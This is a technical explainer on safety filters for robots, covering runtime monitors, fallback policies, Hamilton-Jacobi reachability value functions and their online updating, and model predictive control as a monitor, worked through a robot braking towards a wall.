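# Model predictive control as a runtime monitor and fallback planner for safety-critical robots

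## Runtime monitors, fallback policies and safety value functions

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a machine by planning a short trajectory from its present state, executing only the beginning of it, and then planning again. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used it since the 1980s to hold their processes near target values, and roboticists also use it for safety. A drone or a delivery robot often runs on a task policy, a controller that pursues the robot's task but that nobody can fully verify. Its engineers therefore also want a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the proposed action leaves the robot able to stay safe, and a fallback, which takes over when the check fails. A well-developed theory derives both from a single function that engineers compute before deployment. MPC is another way to get them, and the case for it is strongest when the robot's surroundings,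 body or safety rules change after that computation.

### States that are already lost

The state $x$ of a robot is a list of numbers that suffices to predict what happens next. It holds the robot's own position and speed, and also whatever matters in the environment, such as where a pedestrian stands. At each control cycle $k$ the robot takes an action $u_k$ within the limits of its motors, and the state moves on according to the dynamics

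$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k).$$

The last argument, $w_k$, is the disturbance, which covers everything the model cannot predict. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that brings many rival methods into one framework, uses this one variable to represent wind, worn motors and modelling error.

The designer then defines a failure set $\mathcal{F}$, the states the robot must never enter. These are usually collisions, but not always. The *Syllabus* (2026) for Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety, Andrea Bajcsy's graduate course at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a mobile manipulator that should never cross caution tape.

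Staying outside the failure set at this moment is a weak property. Take a robot rolling straight towards a wall, at distance $d$ and speed $v$, with brakes that can slow it by at most $a$. Full braking brings it to rest after $v/a$ seconds, and over that time it covers $v^2/(2a)$ metres. So it can avoid the wall exactly when

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At $v = 4$ m/s and $a = 2$ m/s², the right-hand side is 4 m, so the robot must start braking by the time it is 4 m away. At 3 m and the same speed, no action can prevent a collision, even though the robot has not hit anything yet and every sensor on board would detect free space ahead.

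Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, work through the same problem with unit acceleration. They distinguish collision states from the "inevitable collision" states that lead to them, such as a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, describe a less obvious case, in which a car's steering angle fails to match the bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road afterwards, but it may already be unable to avoid leaving it.

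What the designer needs, then, is a set of states that the robot can stay inside forever. A set $\Omega$ is controlled-invariant if some policy $\pi$ exists such that

$$f(x, \pi(x), w) \in \Omega \quad \text{for every } x \in \Omega \text{ and every allowed } w.$$

If $\Omega$ also contains no failure states, it is a safe set. The definition is useful because it replaces a check over infinitely many future steps with a check of one step. If the robot can remain in $\Omega$ for one step from every state in $\Omega$, it can remain there indefinitely. In the braking example, the set $d \ge v^2/(2a)$ has this property. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so a robot that starts with half a metre to spare stops half a metre from the wall.

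It is easy to find a safe set. In a static environment, all collision-free positions at rest form one, because a robot that never moves never leaves it. Hsu and colleagues note that some customers would not accept such a robot. The maximal safe set is of more interest because it contains every state from which at least one policy could keep the robot safe. It depends on speed as well as position. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, compute it for a small car on a race track. The safe region shrinks away from the track's edge as the car goes faster, since a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

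The meaning of "every allowed $w$" depends on how the designer models disturbances. A worst-case guarantee holds for every disturbance in a chosen bounded set. A probabilistic guarantee assumes a distribution over disturbances and allows failure with some small probability $\delta$. This may be acceptable for a vacuum cleaner but is much harder to defend for a car, where the rare events are often the fatal ones. Both guarantees depend on their assumptions. For example, a worst-case guarantee no longer applies if the floor is more slippery than the bound allows.

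### Monitor, fallback and intervention

Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with the case of a student pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. While the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover, the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot's role here corresponds to that of a task policy in a robot. The system checked whether a collision was about to become unavoidable, without assessing how well the pilot was flying, and had one recovery manoeuvre ready.

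A safety filter is the general form of this arrangement and sits between the task policy and the robot. Hsu and colleagues divide it into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme, which determines what the robot does when an action fails the monitor's check. The monitor may pass an action only if the robot is not already in failure and the action, under whatever disturbance accompanies it, will leave the robot in a state from which the fallback policy keeps it safe for all time. Whenever the fallback's action would pass this check, the action that the filter sends to the motors must pass it too. The main theorem follows almost immediately from these definitions.

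The theorem is that a robot which starts in a state where the fallback passes the check will never enter the failure set, whatever the task policy proposes. The proof is by induction. After an action passes the check, the robot is in a state where the fallback works. The filter then either allows another action that preserves this property or runs the fallback, which preserves it by definition. The proof doesn't depend on the task policy's objective or how it was built, so the policy could be a neural network that is still being trained. Much work on safe reinforcement learning relies on this. The fallback may never have to run, because the filter can keep the robot safe for its whole working life by allowing only actions that leave the fallback available.

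The difficulty now lies in the monitor, which by definition must pass only safe actions but may also reject safe ones. A monitor that rejects everything except standing still satisfies the theorem. Two filters with the same guarantee can therefore differ enormously in how much work the robot gets done, depending on how good the fallback is and how closely the check matches what the fallback can actually do.

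A monitor can also work without a precomputed function. Hsu and colleagues derive a guarantee for a robot that moves through an unmapped building and brakes as its fallback. The filter rejects any action after which the robot could no longer stop within the space it has already seen to be free. This works because the known free space in a static building only grows, so a stopping manoeuvre that was safe a moment ago is still safe. That step of the proof no longer holds if a door can close or a person can walk in.

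The simplest intervention scheme is a switch that either passes the proposed action through or replaces it with the fallback. Its known defect is chatter. If the task policy keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe set, the filter repeatedly overrides and releases it. Wabersich and colleagues show this on an inverted pendulum that must stay within 0.3 radians of upright, with a desired input that alternates between full torque one way and full torque the other for six seconds. A switching filter with a simple linear fallback keeps every constraint, but the torque chatters badly near the boundary, and the safe set covers only a small part of the permitted region. The usual remedy for chatter is to look for the action closest to the proposed one that still passes the check, and the remedy for the small safe set is to compute a larger one.

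### One function for both jobs

Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability computes the largest possible safe set, together with a policy that keeps the robot in it. It starts from a margin function $g(x)$ that is negative inside the failure set and non-negative outside, typically the distance to the nearest failure state. For the robot and the wall, $g$ is just $d$, and failure means $d < 0$. The method then works backwards in time from a final step $H$:

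$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\; \max_{u}\, \min_{w}\, V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,w)\big) \Big\}, \qquad V_H(x) = g(x).$$

$V_k(x)$ is the smallest margin between step $k$ and the final step $H$ under the best policy and the worst disturbances. At step $H$, only the current margin remains, so $V_H = g$. At each earlier step, the robot takes the action that leads to the best continuation (the maximum over $u$) against the worst disturbance (the minimum over $w$). The outer minimum with $g(x)$ includes the current margin, so a safe future cannot offset a collision now, and the value equals the current margin if that is the smallest on the whole trajectory.

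The inner minimum makes the recursion cautious by assuming the worst disturbance. Suppose the floor allows braking anywhere between 1.6 and 2 m/s². The minimum uses 1.6, so a robot moving at 4 m/s needs 5 m to stop instead of 4 m. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) uses a recursion of the same form, with a disturbance that includes wind, adversarial agents and unmodelled friction. Without disturbances, the inner minimum disappears, leaving what Wang and colleagues call the safety Bellman equation.

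The idea of answering a yes-or-no question by grading outcomes on a scale goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who worked on pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. Isaacs showed that one can determine whether a pursuer catches an evader by having the pursuer minimise their closest distance and the evader maximise it, then checking whether that distance falls below the capture radius. Strategies that are optimal for the graded game are also optimal for the yes-or-no game. In HJ reachability, the controller plays the evader and the disturbance plays the pursuer.

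As the recursion runs further back, the values usually stop changing. The wall shows why. At $d = 3$ m and $v = 4$ m/s, with half a second to go, the best the robot can secure is a margin of 1.25 m. With a full second it is zero. With two seconds it is −1 m, and there it stays however much more time one adds, since two seconds is how long the robot takes to stop. The settled function $V(x)$ is the safety value function, and for this example (without disturbances, and for a robot moving towards the wall) it has a closed form:

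$$V(d, v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Where $V$ is negative, failure cannot be prevented. The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ make up the maximal safe set. This gives the monitor: pass the task policy's action $u$ if $\min_w V(f(x,u,w)) \ge 0$, that is, if even the worst next state still has a non-negative value. The same function gives the fallback, which is the action that maximises that same quantity:

$$\pi^*(x) = \arg\max_{u}\, \min_{w}\, V\big(f(x,u,w)\big).$$

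In an example with a control cycle of 0.1 s, the task policy always proposes to keep rolling at 4 m/s. At 4.5 m from the wall, this action leads to 4.1 m, where $V = 0.1$, so the filter allows it. At 4.1 m, the same action would lead to 3.7 m, where $V = -0.3$, so the filter rejects it and brakes. Braking brings the robot to 3.71 m at 3.8 m/s, where $V$ is still 0.1. The monitor evaluates the state after the proposed action. If it checked only the current state, it would allow the robot to keep rolling at 4.1 m, and by the next check the robot could no longer stop before the wall.

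The size and gradient of $V$ are useful as well as its sign. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the size shows how much room the robot has left, and the gradient shows which way to dodge from where it is. For many vehicles, the best evasion is abrupt. In the race-car model of Wang and colleagues, the optimal fallback sets the acceleration and the turning command each to one of its limits, chosen only by the sign of the gradient. This abruptness is one more reason why designers smooth the intervention.

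A filter built on the exact $V$ is the least restrictive possible because it overrides only actions that would immediately take the robot out of the maximal safe set. Hsu and colleagues draw from this a separation principle, under which designers can build the filter without knowing the task and optimise the task policy as if the robot could not fail, without losing any performance that safety would have permitted.

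### What a grid costs

The braking example has a formula for $V$, but most robots don't, so the standard solver stores $V$ as a table over a grid of states. The value at each state depends on the values at its possible next states, which depend on their own successors, and the robot's path isn't known in advance. The table therefore has to cover every combination of the state variables, which takes $M^n$ entries for $n$ variables with $M$ grid points each.

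With 100 points each for distance and speed, the table has 10,000 entries, which is small. The race car has five state variables (two for position, then heading, speed and turn rate), and Wang and colleagues use a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points. That is about 159 million entries, and the solver has to go over all of them at every backward step. A sixth variable with only 50 points would bring the count to 8 billion, or about 32 gigabytes at four bytes each. The table for a drone model with twelve variables would be too large at any useful resolution.

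A coarser grid saves memory but loses accuracy. Halving the grid spacing in five dimensions multiplies the entries by 32 and roughly doubles the number of time steps, because a finer grid needs shorter time steps for numerical stability. The total computation therefore grows about 64-fold. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at six state variables on standard hardware, in line with Hsu and colleagues. Even small problems take seconds to minutes, according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, whereas a control cycle lasts a fraction of a second, so the computation is normally done offline.

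Neural networks have made it possible to approximate value functions in higher dimensions. Feng and colleagues train a network to satisfy the recursion approximately, stepping backwards from the final time in windows, and obtain accurate value functions on benchmark problems with up to 80 state variables. They also train a filter for a small racing car that takes more than 16,000 sensor values as input. It avoided collisions on tracks that were not in its training, including on a physical car. This result matters for the argument about change, because a function that takes the walls as input does not go out of date when they move. However, a learned value function is still an approximation, and Hsu and colleagues warn that filters relying on neural networks in this way come with no guarantee by themselves. A network can also take as input only the kinds of variation that its designers included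 in training.

### When the stored function no longer fits

*Updating Safety Online*, a set of lecture slides by Bajcsy, lists what a robot may meet at deployment that the offline computation did not include: new safety constraints, changed dynamics, reduced control authority, an uncertain environment, and uncertainty in learned components. In the wall example, suppose the floor is wet and the brakes deliver only 1 m/s², half of what the designers assumed. At 4 m/s the robot now needs 8 m to stop. At 6 m from the wall, the stored function still returns $V = 2$, a comfortable safety margin, but the true value is −2. Full braking is still the correct fallback action, but the monitor will trigger it too late. With a new obstacle off to one side, the fallback itself could be wrong and steer the robot into the obstacle.

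One response is to repair the value function during operation. Another, raised by Bajcsy (2026) in the lecture *runtime monitoring recovery via VLMs*, is to replace the precomputed monitor and fallback when they may no longer be valid. The lecture's candidate replacement is MPC. The robot measures its current state, optimises a trajectory from that state over a horizon of $H$ steps, subject to the dynamics and constraints as it now understands them, executes only the first action, and then repeats the process from the state it actually reaches. This optimisation problem belongs to the same family as the HJ recursion, but the robot solves it only for its current state and over a horizon much shorter than its task. The robot on the wet floor can therefore use 1 m/s² in its next plan, provided it has noticed that the floor is wet. Hobbs and colleagues see the same advantage in any method that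 checks trajectories online, since a change in the model requires updating the simulation's parameters rather than recomputing a set. They add that such a method is only as good as its forecast, which may become less accurate as the trajectory gets longer.

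## Updating a precomputed value function when conditions change

A stored safety value function depends on four things fixed in advance: the failure set, the dynamics, the motor limits and the disturbance bounds. Any of these can change during everyday operation. A coffee spill in a corridor enlarges the failure set, and picking up a parcel changes a quadcopter's dynamics. An engine fault can halve a vehicle's maximum turn rate, and the wind can rise above the assumed bound.

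The direction of the change matters a great deal. If the floor has more grip than the designers assumed and allows braking at 4 m/s², the stored function makes a robot moving at 4 m/s brake 4 m from the wall when 2 m would do, which loses a little time. If the floor has less grip, the robot can crash.

### The collision on the wet floor

On the wet floor of the earlier example, where the brakes deliver only half of the assumed 2 m/s², a robot approaching the wall at 4 m/s must start braking 8 m away. The monitor lets it roll past that point and raises no objection for another second, until the robot is 4 m from the wall and the stored value reaches zero. Then the fallback brakes as hard as it can. Over the remaining 4 m the speed drops only to

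$$v = \sqrt{4^2 - 2 \cdot 1 \cdot 4} = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.8 \text{ m/s},$$

and the robot hits the wall at that speed. The monitor and the fallback both worked exactly as designed.

The robot can use the stored function to detect the error. Under full braking, $d - v^2/4$ should stay constant, but on the wet floor it falls at $v/2$, which is initially 2 m per second. The robot can detect this drop only once it is braking, which is 4 m too late, so it has to find out about the floor earlier, for instance from a brief brake test.

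Most of the methods below assume that the robot already knows what has changed, so the remaining problem is to update the value function in time. At 4 m/s, the robot travels 4 m during each second of computation. If it discovers the wet floor 12 m from the wall, it has one second to correct its value function.

### Starting from the old solution

Warm-starting runs the HJ recursion with the new margin, dynamics and bounds, but starts from the old value function instead of from $g$. If little has changed, the old value function is already close to the new one.

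In *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) proved that whatever function the computation starts from, the function it converges to never exceeds the true new value, so any remaining error makes the robot more cautious. They also proved that the result is exact if the old function is at least as high as the new one everywhere. A larger failure set, weaker actuators and stronger disturbances can only lower the true value, so they all meet this condition, as does the wet floor.

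The warm-started value is exact only once the computation has finished. For the robot at 6 m and 4 m/s, the true value on the wet floor is −2 m. After $\tau$ seconds of backward time, the warm-started value is the old function evaluated at the state the robot reaches by braking on the wet floor for $\tau$ seconds. For $\tau$ up to 4 s, this equals $2 - 2\tau + \tau^2/4$.

| Backward time $\tau$ | Value when started from $g$ | Value when started from the old function |
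|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6 m | 2 m |
| 1 s | 2.5 m | 0.25 m |
| 2 s | 0 m | −1 m |
| 4 s | −2 m | −2 m |

The warm-started values are closer to the correct values until both computations converge, but they approach them from above. A robot that used the unconverged function at $\tau = 1$ s would still classify its state as safe, even though it could no longer avoid the wall.

If conditions improve, the intermediate values lie between the old function and the new one, so the robot can safely use any of them. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) extends this reasoning to control barrier functions, which are related safety functions that limit how fast the robot may approach the edge of its safe set. Each iteration keeps a conservative function conservative and makes an invalid one less unsafe. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems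 using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) also starts from the old function, for robots that revise their disturbance bounds as they learn.

The time saved varies a lot. On a two-variable model much like the robot and the wall, Herbert and colleagues cut the computation from 21.4 to 7.7 seconds after an increase in disturbances, but only from 6.5 to 6.0 seconds after a loss of control authority. When the failure set shrank, warm-starting took 9.3 seconds and starting afresh took 6.0. For a quadcopter model with ten state variables, they raised the mass by 5% and the bound on horizontal wind by 50%. The update took 2.8 hours instead of 3.65, which is still longer than a quadcopter can hover. The computation was feasible only because the model splits into three subsystems, two with four variables and one with two.

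### Updating only the states that changed

A new obstacle or a newly mapped corner usually affects only nearby states. In *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019) use this fact to update the value function for a robot exploring a building without a map. They treat everything the robot hasn't seen as an obstacle. When the sensor reveals free space, they give the newly free states their new margin $g$ as a starting value and keep the old values everywhere else.

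Their local algorithm keeps a list of states to recompute. The list starts with the newly free states and their neighbours on the grid. The algorithm updates the value of every state on the list by one time step, drops the states whose value did not change, adds the neighbours of the others, and repeats until the list is empty.

Warm starts and local updates are much faster than a full solution. In a simulation of a car with three state variables and a camera, a full solution took 51.7 seconds on average, a warm-started one 12.5 seconds and a local update 0.9 seconds. Bajcsy's slides give the same figures. With a laser scanner and the same planner, the times were 25.3, 3.8 and 1.2 seconds. The local updates wrongly counted about 0.5% of states as unsafe with the camera, and about half that with the scanner. All the computations ran in MATLAB on a desktop computer, without parallel processing.

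In this setting, a slow update delays the robot but does not make it less safe. As with the braking filter for an unmapped building, known free space only grows, so the robot can rely on the old function until the new one is ready. Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with a learned planner that steered from camera images. The robot drove into a chair without the filter but reached its goal with it. They had mapped the room beforehand and gave the filter only the parts of the map that the camera could currently see. The safety guarantee assumes that nothing in the building moves and that the sensor makes no mistakes within its range.

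On the wet floor, by contrast, weaker brakes change the value of every state in which the robot is moving towards the wall, so the list of states to recompute would cover much of the grid. The old function is also unsafe to use in the meantime. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima et al., 2026) addresses such changes with both warm-started and local updates. Its ground robots and quadcopters adapted during operation to unexpected obstacles and to wind that was not in the model. The method guarantees that the updates eventually recover a safe function, but not that the robot will still be in a safe state by then.

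### Safety rules that arrive in words

In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this delay for a change that no map would show. A person tells the robot to avoid an area, such as a workout mat or a zone marked with caution tape. A vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, draws a box around the object in the camera image. The system projects the box onto the floor using the camera's depth readings, adds that floor area to the failure set, and warm-starts the HJ computation.

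One experiment compared four robots in two simulated homes, with and without a safety filter and with and without the spoken instruction. Only the robot that had both the filter and the instruction avoided the walls and followed the new rule. A planner that received the instruction but had no filter either hit something or slowed down, failed to find a way around the forbidden rug and drove over it. In a test on a real robot, with an area marked off by caution tape, the full system took 26 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 18 for a planner that cut through the taped area.

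Updating the value function took 3 seconds in the timing study, while the simulated robot moved at up to 1 m/s and could not stop, because its minimum speed was 0.1 m/s. When the instruction came 12 seconds into the run, the robot was already too close to avoid the mat completely, and the filter could only steer it off as quickly as possible. The wording of the instruction also affected how much area the system marked as hazardous. Told to avoid the "floormat and weights", it marked an area 0.83 times the true size. Told to avoid the "exercise station", it marked an area 4.04 times the true size, which covered most of the room. Marking too large an area makes the robot less useful, but marking too small an area leaves part of the hazard outside the failure set, which HJ computation cannot correct.

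### Preparing for changes in advance

If designers know what kind of change to expect, they can do the heavy computation beforehand. In the example of the robot and the wall, the formula $V(d, v; a) = d - v^2/(2a)$ covers every braking strength, so the robot only has to insert $a = 1$ when it finds the floor wet. At 6 m and 4 m/s, the value immediately changes from 2 to −2.

Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, update the value function for systems that have no formula for it. They treat each uncertain parameter as an extra state variable that stays constant, and solve the enlarged problem offline. Each parameter would multiply the size of a grid-based table, so they train a neural network to satisfy the HJ equation instead. During operation, an update takes one query to the network with the new parameter value.

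Their main example is Air3D, a standard benchmark in which one vehicle tries to evade a pursuer. The three state variables are the relative position in two dimensions and the relative heading. Training took 75 minutes, hardly longer than for a single fixed parameter. In one test, an engine fault halved the evader's maximum turn rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second. A filter with the old value function let the evader keep heading for the goal and intervened too late to prevent a collision. The conditioned filter turned the evader away at once, and it narrowly escaped, partly by luck. The fault had put it in a state from which the pursuer could force a collision, but the engine recovered in time. Some changes leave no controller able to prevent failure.

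A parameter can also represent the robot's confidence in a prediction. In another simulation by Borquez and colleagues, a person walks towards a known goal and swerves around an obstacle the robot has not modelled. The robot's confidence in its prediction drops, the region the person might enter grows, and the robot gives the person more room. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies the same idea to driving. Bajcsy's slides include an example on real traffic data in which a confidence-based filter completed a merge, while a filter that always assumed worst-case behaviour from the other driver aborted it.

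Borquez and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for their networks, which later work shows is a serious gap. According to Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, a single network covering a whole family of safety problems is bound to make errors, and ordinary training does not push those errors towards caution. They also prove that, for problems without disturbances, any reasonably smooth function that has the right final values and satisfies the HJ equation almost everywhere lies on or above the true value. A network can therefore score perfectly on its training objective and still classify unsafe states as safe.

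Jang and Xiao's remedy is to train the network on an inequality meant to keep its value function below the true value wherever it classifies a state as safe, while rewarding it for classifying as many states as possible as safe. The network takes the obstacles as input, but only those near enough to matter within the time horizon. It handles at most six discs at once, and when there are more, the system merges some of them into larger discs, which can only make it more cautious. For a simple car model, this was the only method they tested that had almost no collisions and still recognised about as many safe states as a network trained separately for each scene. It also reduced collisions for a quadcopter with ten state variables. However, the inequality is a training target, and Jang and Xiao do not claim that the trained network satisfies it everywhere.

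### Combining one filter per obstacle

Another way to prepare is to compute a filter for each possible obstacle and combine the relevant ones during operation. Combining them by allowing only actions that every filter accepts can lead the robot into a dead end. Suppose the robot can avoid one obstacle only by swerving left and another only by swerving right. Because each filter accounts for only one obstacle, both allow the robot to approach until it is so close that no action satisfies both filters.

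Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, solve this problem for shields, which are safety filters that engineers compute on a simplified model with finitely many states. Their method first intersects the actions that the individual shields allow. It then deletes every state in which no action remains, along with every action that could lead to such a state. These deletions can create new dead ends, so the method repeats them until none remain. The result is the most permissive shield for the simplified model.

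In the tests, the robot sees a 2 m by 2 m square around itself, which the coarsest grid divides into 400 cells. Any combination of cells may contain obstacles, so preparing a shield for every case would take $2^{400}$ computations. The method instead computes one shield per cell in advance, which took 3 to 19 minutes in total, depending on the grid. Combining these shields during operation took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step. This is up to five times faster than computing a new shield, but still slow for a robot whose model advances in 0.1-second steps.

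Switching shields can be unsafe because the robot may be in a state that the new shield does not cover. Corsi and colleagues therefore keep the old shield until a new one covers the robot's current state, and treat everything outside the visible square as an obstacle. They prove that this is safe as long as the obstacles do not move, but in some simulations the robot got stuck.

### Recomputing everything in the control loop

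All of these methods try to avoid a full HJ solution during operation because it takes too long, but small models can now be solved quickly enough. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that recomputes the complete value function on a grid many times per second. The solver uses the standard numerical scheme. It is fast because it combines many small operations into one, keeps the data in the processor's fast memory, and uses 32-bit arithmetic, which is 21 to 33 times faster here than 64-bit arithmetic.

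They timed it on an RTX 4000 Ada workstation graphics card and a Jetson AGX Thor, an onboard computer for robots.

| Problem | Grid | Workstation card | Onboard computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle drifting in constant wind (2D) | 200² | 6.8 ms (147 Hz) | 18.6 ms (54 Hz) |
| Air3D (3D) | 51³ | 8.9 ms (112 Hz) | 28.9 ms (35 Hz) |
| Air3D (3D) | 101³ | 102 ms (9.8 Hz) | 355 ms (2.8 Hz) |
| Two-vehicle pursuit (4D) | 31⁴ | 16.4 ms (61 Hz) | 53.9 ms (19 Hz) |
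| Two-vehicle pursuit (4D) | 51⁴ | 222 ms (4.5 Hz) | no figure |

On the workstation card, the solver was 5.9 to 17.5 times faster than a widely used research library at the same precision. With 32-bit arithmetic, the unsafe set was identical to the 64-bit result in two and three dimensions and differed in at most 0.1% of cells in four dimensions. Weekly and Bayen recommend treating a thin band along the set's boundary as uncertain.

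This removes most of the problem for the robot and the wall, a system with only two state variables. If the solution takes about as long as their two-dimensional example on the workstation card, a robot moving at 4 m/s travels 3 cm before it has a new function. The robot can also wait for the computation to converge instead of using half-finished values. An engineer could use the new function to constrain the end of a short MPC plan. The common argument for MPC, that HJ reachability must be computed offline, therefore fails for models with two or three variables and is weaker than before for models with four.

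The grid becomes a limitation at four variables. With 31 points per variable, a room 10 m wide has a grid point every 33 cm, which is coarse for a robot passing through a doorway. Going from 31 to 51 points multiplies the number of cells by 7.3, but the computation time increased 13.5-fold, partly because the time steps were shorter. The solver does not handle five variables. If it did, and the time per cell stayed the same, the earlier race-car grid of 159 million points would take almost three seconds.

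Weekly and Bayen have also not yet shown that faster updates make a robot safer. Their closed-loop demonstration simulates six quadcopters fighting wildfires. The solver works out which aircraft can reach each location first as the wind shifts, but it does not act as a safety filter. They say an experiment is still needed to compare a filter recomputed online, one computed in advance and one based on a neural network, all on the same robot and under disturbances that change during the mission.

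### High dimension and unforeseen changes

With a grid solver, an engineer can handle almost any change by replacing $f$, $g$ or the bounds and solving again, but this works only for models with few variables. Neural networks can handle more variables. Borquez and colleagues trained one for three vehicles, with nine state variables and three parameters. However, engineers have to choose the parameters and their ranges before training the network.

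The value function of a drone with twelve state variables is too large to store on a grid. After a propeller cracks, a conditioned network could help if its parameters included a loss of thrust on a single rotor. If they included only wind and payload, the network could at best be given the combination of wind and payload that most resembles a cracked propeller, and nothing guarantees that the resulting value would be conservative. Borquez and colleagues leave changes that do not fit a parameter to future work. Jang and Xiao add a runtime check that flags obstacle arrangements outside the training range. Such a check can show that the stored value is unreliable, but the robot still needs another way to decide whether its next action is safe.

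## Receding-horizon optimisation as a monitor

MPC checks an action by searching for a plan that starts with it, avoids every failure state for the next few seconds and ends in a known safe set. If such a plan exists, the action passes.

### The planning problem and one control cycle

At cycle $k$ the planner chooses $H$ actions. The subscript $i|k$ means "$i$ steps ahead, as planned at cycle $k$".

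$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_{0|k},\dots,u_{H-1|k}}\quad & \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \ell(x_{i|k}, u_{i|k}) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{0|k} = x_k, \\
& x_{i|k} \notin \mathcal{F}, \quad u_{i|k} \in \mathcal{U}, \\
& x_{i+1|k} = f(x_{i|k}, u_{i|k}, 0), \\
& x_{H|k} \in \Omega_f.
\end{aligned}
$$

The cost $\ell$ encodes preferences, such as saving energy or staying near a route. The constraints require the plan to start from the measured state, avoid the failure set, respect the motor limits $\mathcal{U}$ and follow the dynamics. The zero in the dynamics means that the plan assumes no disturbance. Designers usually compensate with constraint tightening, which means planning with stricter limits than the real ones. The last line, the terminal condition, requires the plan to end in a known safe set $\Omega_f$, called the terminal set, so that the robot has a way to stay safe after the plan runs out.

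In the example of the robot and the wall, the terminal set contains the states in which the robot stands still without having hit the wall. Suppose a cycle lasts 0.1 s and the horizon is 50 steps, or 5 s. At 9 m from the wall and 4 m/s, with brakes that deliver 2 m/s², the planner can easily find a plan in which the robot rolls on for a while and then stops. The robot executes the first 0.1 s of this plan and is now 8.6 m from the wall. It then detects that the floor is wet and the brakes deliver only 1 m/s². The next planning problem uses the new deceleration. Stopping now takes 8 m, so in any plan that satisfies the constraints, the robot rolls for at most one more step before it brakes. The stored value function in the earlier example let the robot roll on until it was 4 m from the wall.

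| Part of the problem | In the example | Can it change from one cycle to the next? |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | 8.6 m, 4 m/s | Yes, from the sensors |
| Dynamics and motor limits | Braking up to 1 m/s² | Yes, from the latest estimate |
| Failure set | Behind the wall | Yes, from the current map or a new rule |
| Cost or proposed action | Keep rolling | Yes, from the task |
| Terminal set | At rest, in front of the wall | Only if it is simple to restate |
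| Horizon | 5 s | Within the limits of the computer |

Whether the terminal set adapts to changes at runtime depends on how it is defined. A set defined as "at rest and not in collision" adapts to a new obstacle automatically, because the planner only has to check the final position against the current map. Other terminal sets are computed offline for a particular controller, and a change in the dynamics can invalidate them just as it can invalidate a value function.

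The robot's current state is also uncertain, since its sensors give only an estimate. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, by Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, pairs the planner with an observer, an algorithm that estimates the state from noisy measurements and bounds the error in that estimate. The planner then leaves enough room for every state the robot might be in. The paper demonstrates this on a simulated mass on a spring.

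### Feasibility as a verdict

A planning problem is feasible if at least one sequence of actions satisfies all its constraints. To use the planner as a monitor, the designer adds the constraint $u_{0|k} = u^{\text{task}}_k$, which fixes the first action to the one the task policy proposes. If the problem is still feasible, the robot can take the proposed action and have a safe way to continue. Otherwise, the monitor rejects the action. The check does not use the objective function, so the solver can stop at the first plan that satisfies the constraints.

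In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) try to call the solver as rarely as possible. They first simulate the learned policy for $T$ steps and let it act if the simulated trajectory is safe. Otherwise they solve the feasibility problem with the first action fixed. If that fails, they free the first action and solve again, and the robot executes the first action of the new plan. If this problem also has no solution, a violation within $T$ steps is inevitable according to the model, but the robot has some warning. A single control cycle can therefore require $T$ policy evaluations and two optimisations, and the computation takes longest when the robot is in danger. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues also use the interventions as training data, so that the policy needs fewer of them.

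Their problem has no terminal condition, so an action that passes is shown to be safe for only $T$ steps. On a dry floor, a robot moving at 4 m/s needs 4 m to stop. At 3.5 m from the wall, it would still pass such a check with a horizon of 1 s, because by braking it can still be short of the wall a second later.

### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, get the verdict and the replacement from a single optimisation. Their predictive safety filter keeps the dynamics, constraints and terminal condition but replaces the cost with the distance between the first planned action and the proposal:

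$$\min_{u_{0|k},\dots,u_{H-1|k}} \big\| u_{0|k} - u^{\text{task}}_k \big\|.$$

If the minimum is zero, the proposed action has a safe continuation and goes to the motors unchanged. If it is positive, the proposed action has no safe continuation, and the first action of the solution is the closest action that has one. In both cases, the remaining actions in the solution form a fallback plan.

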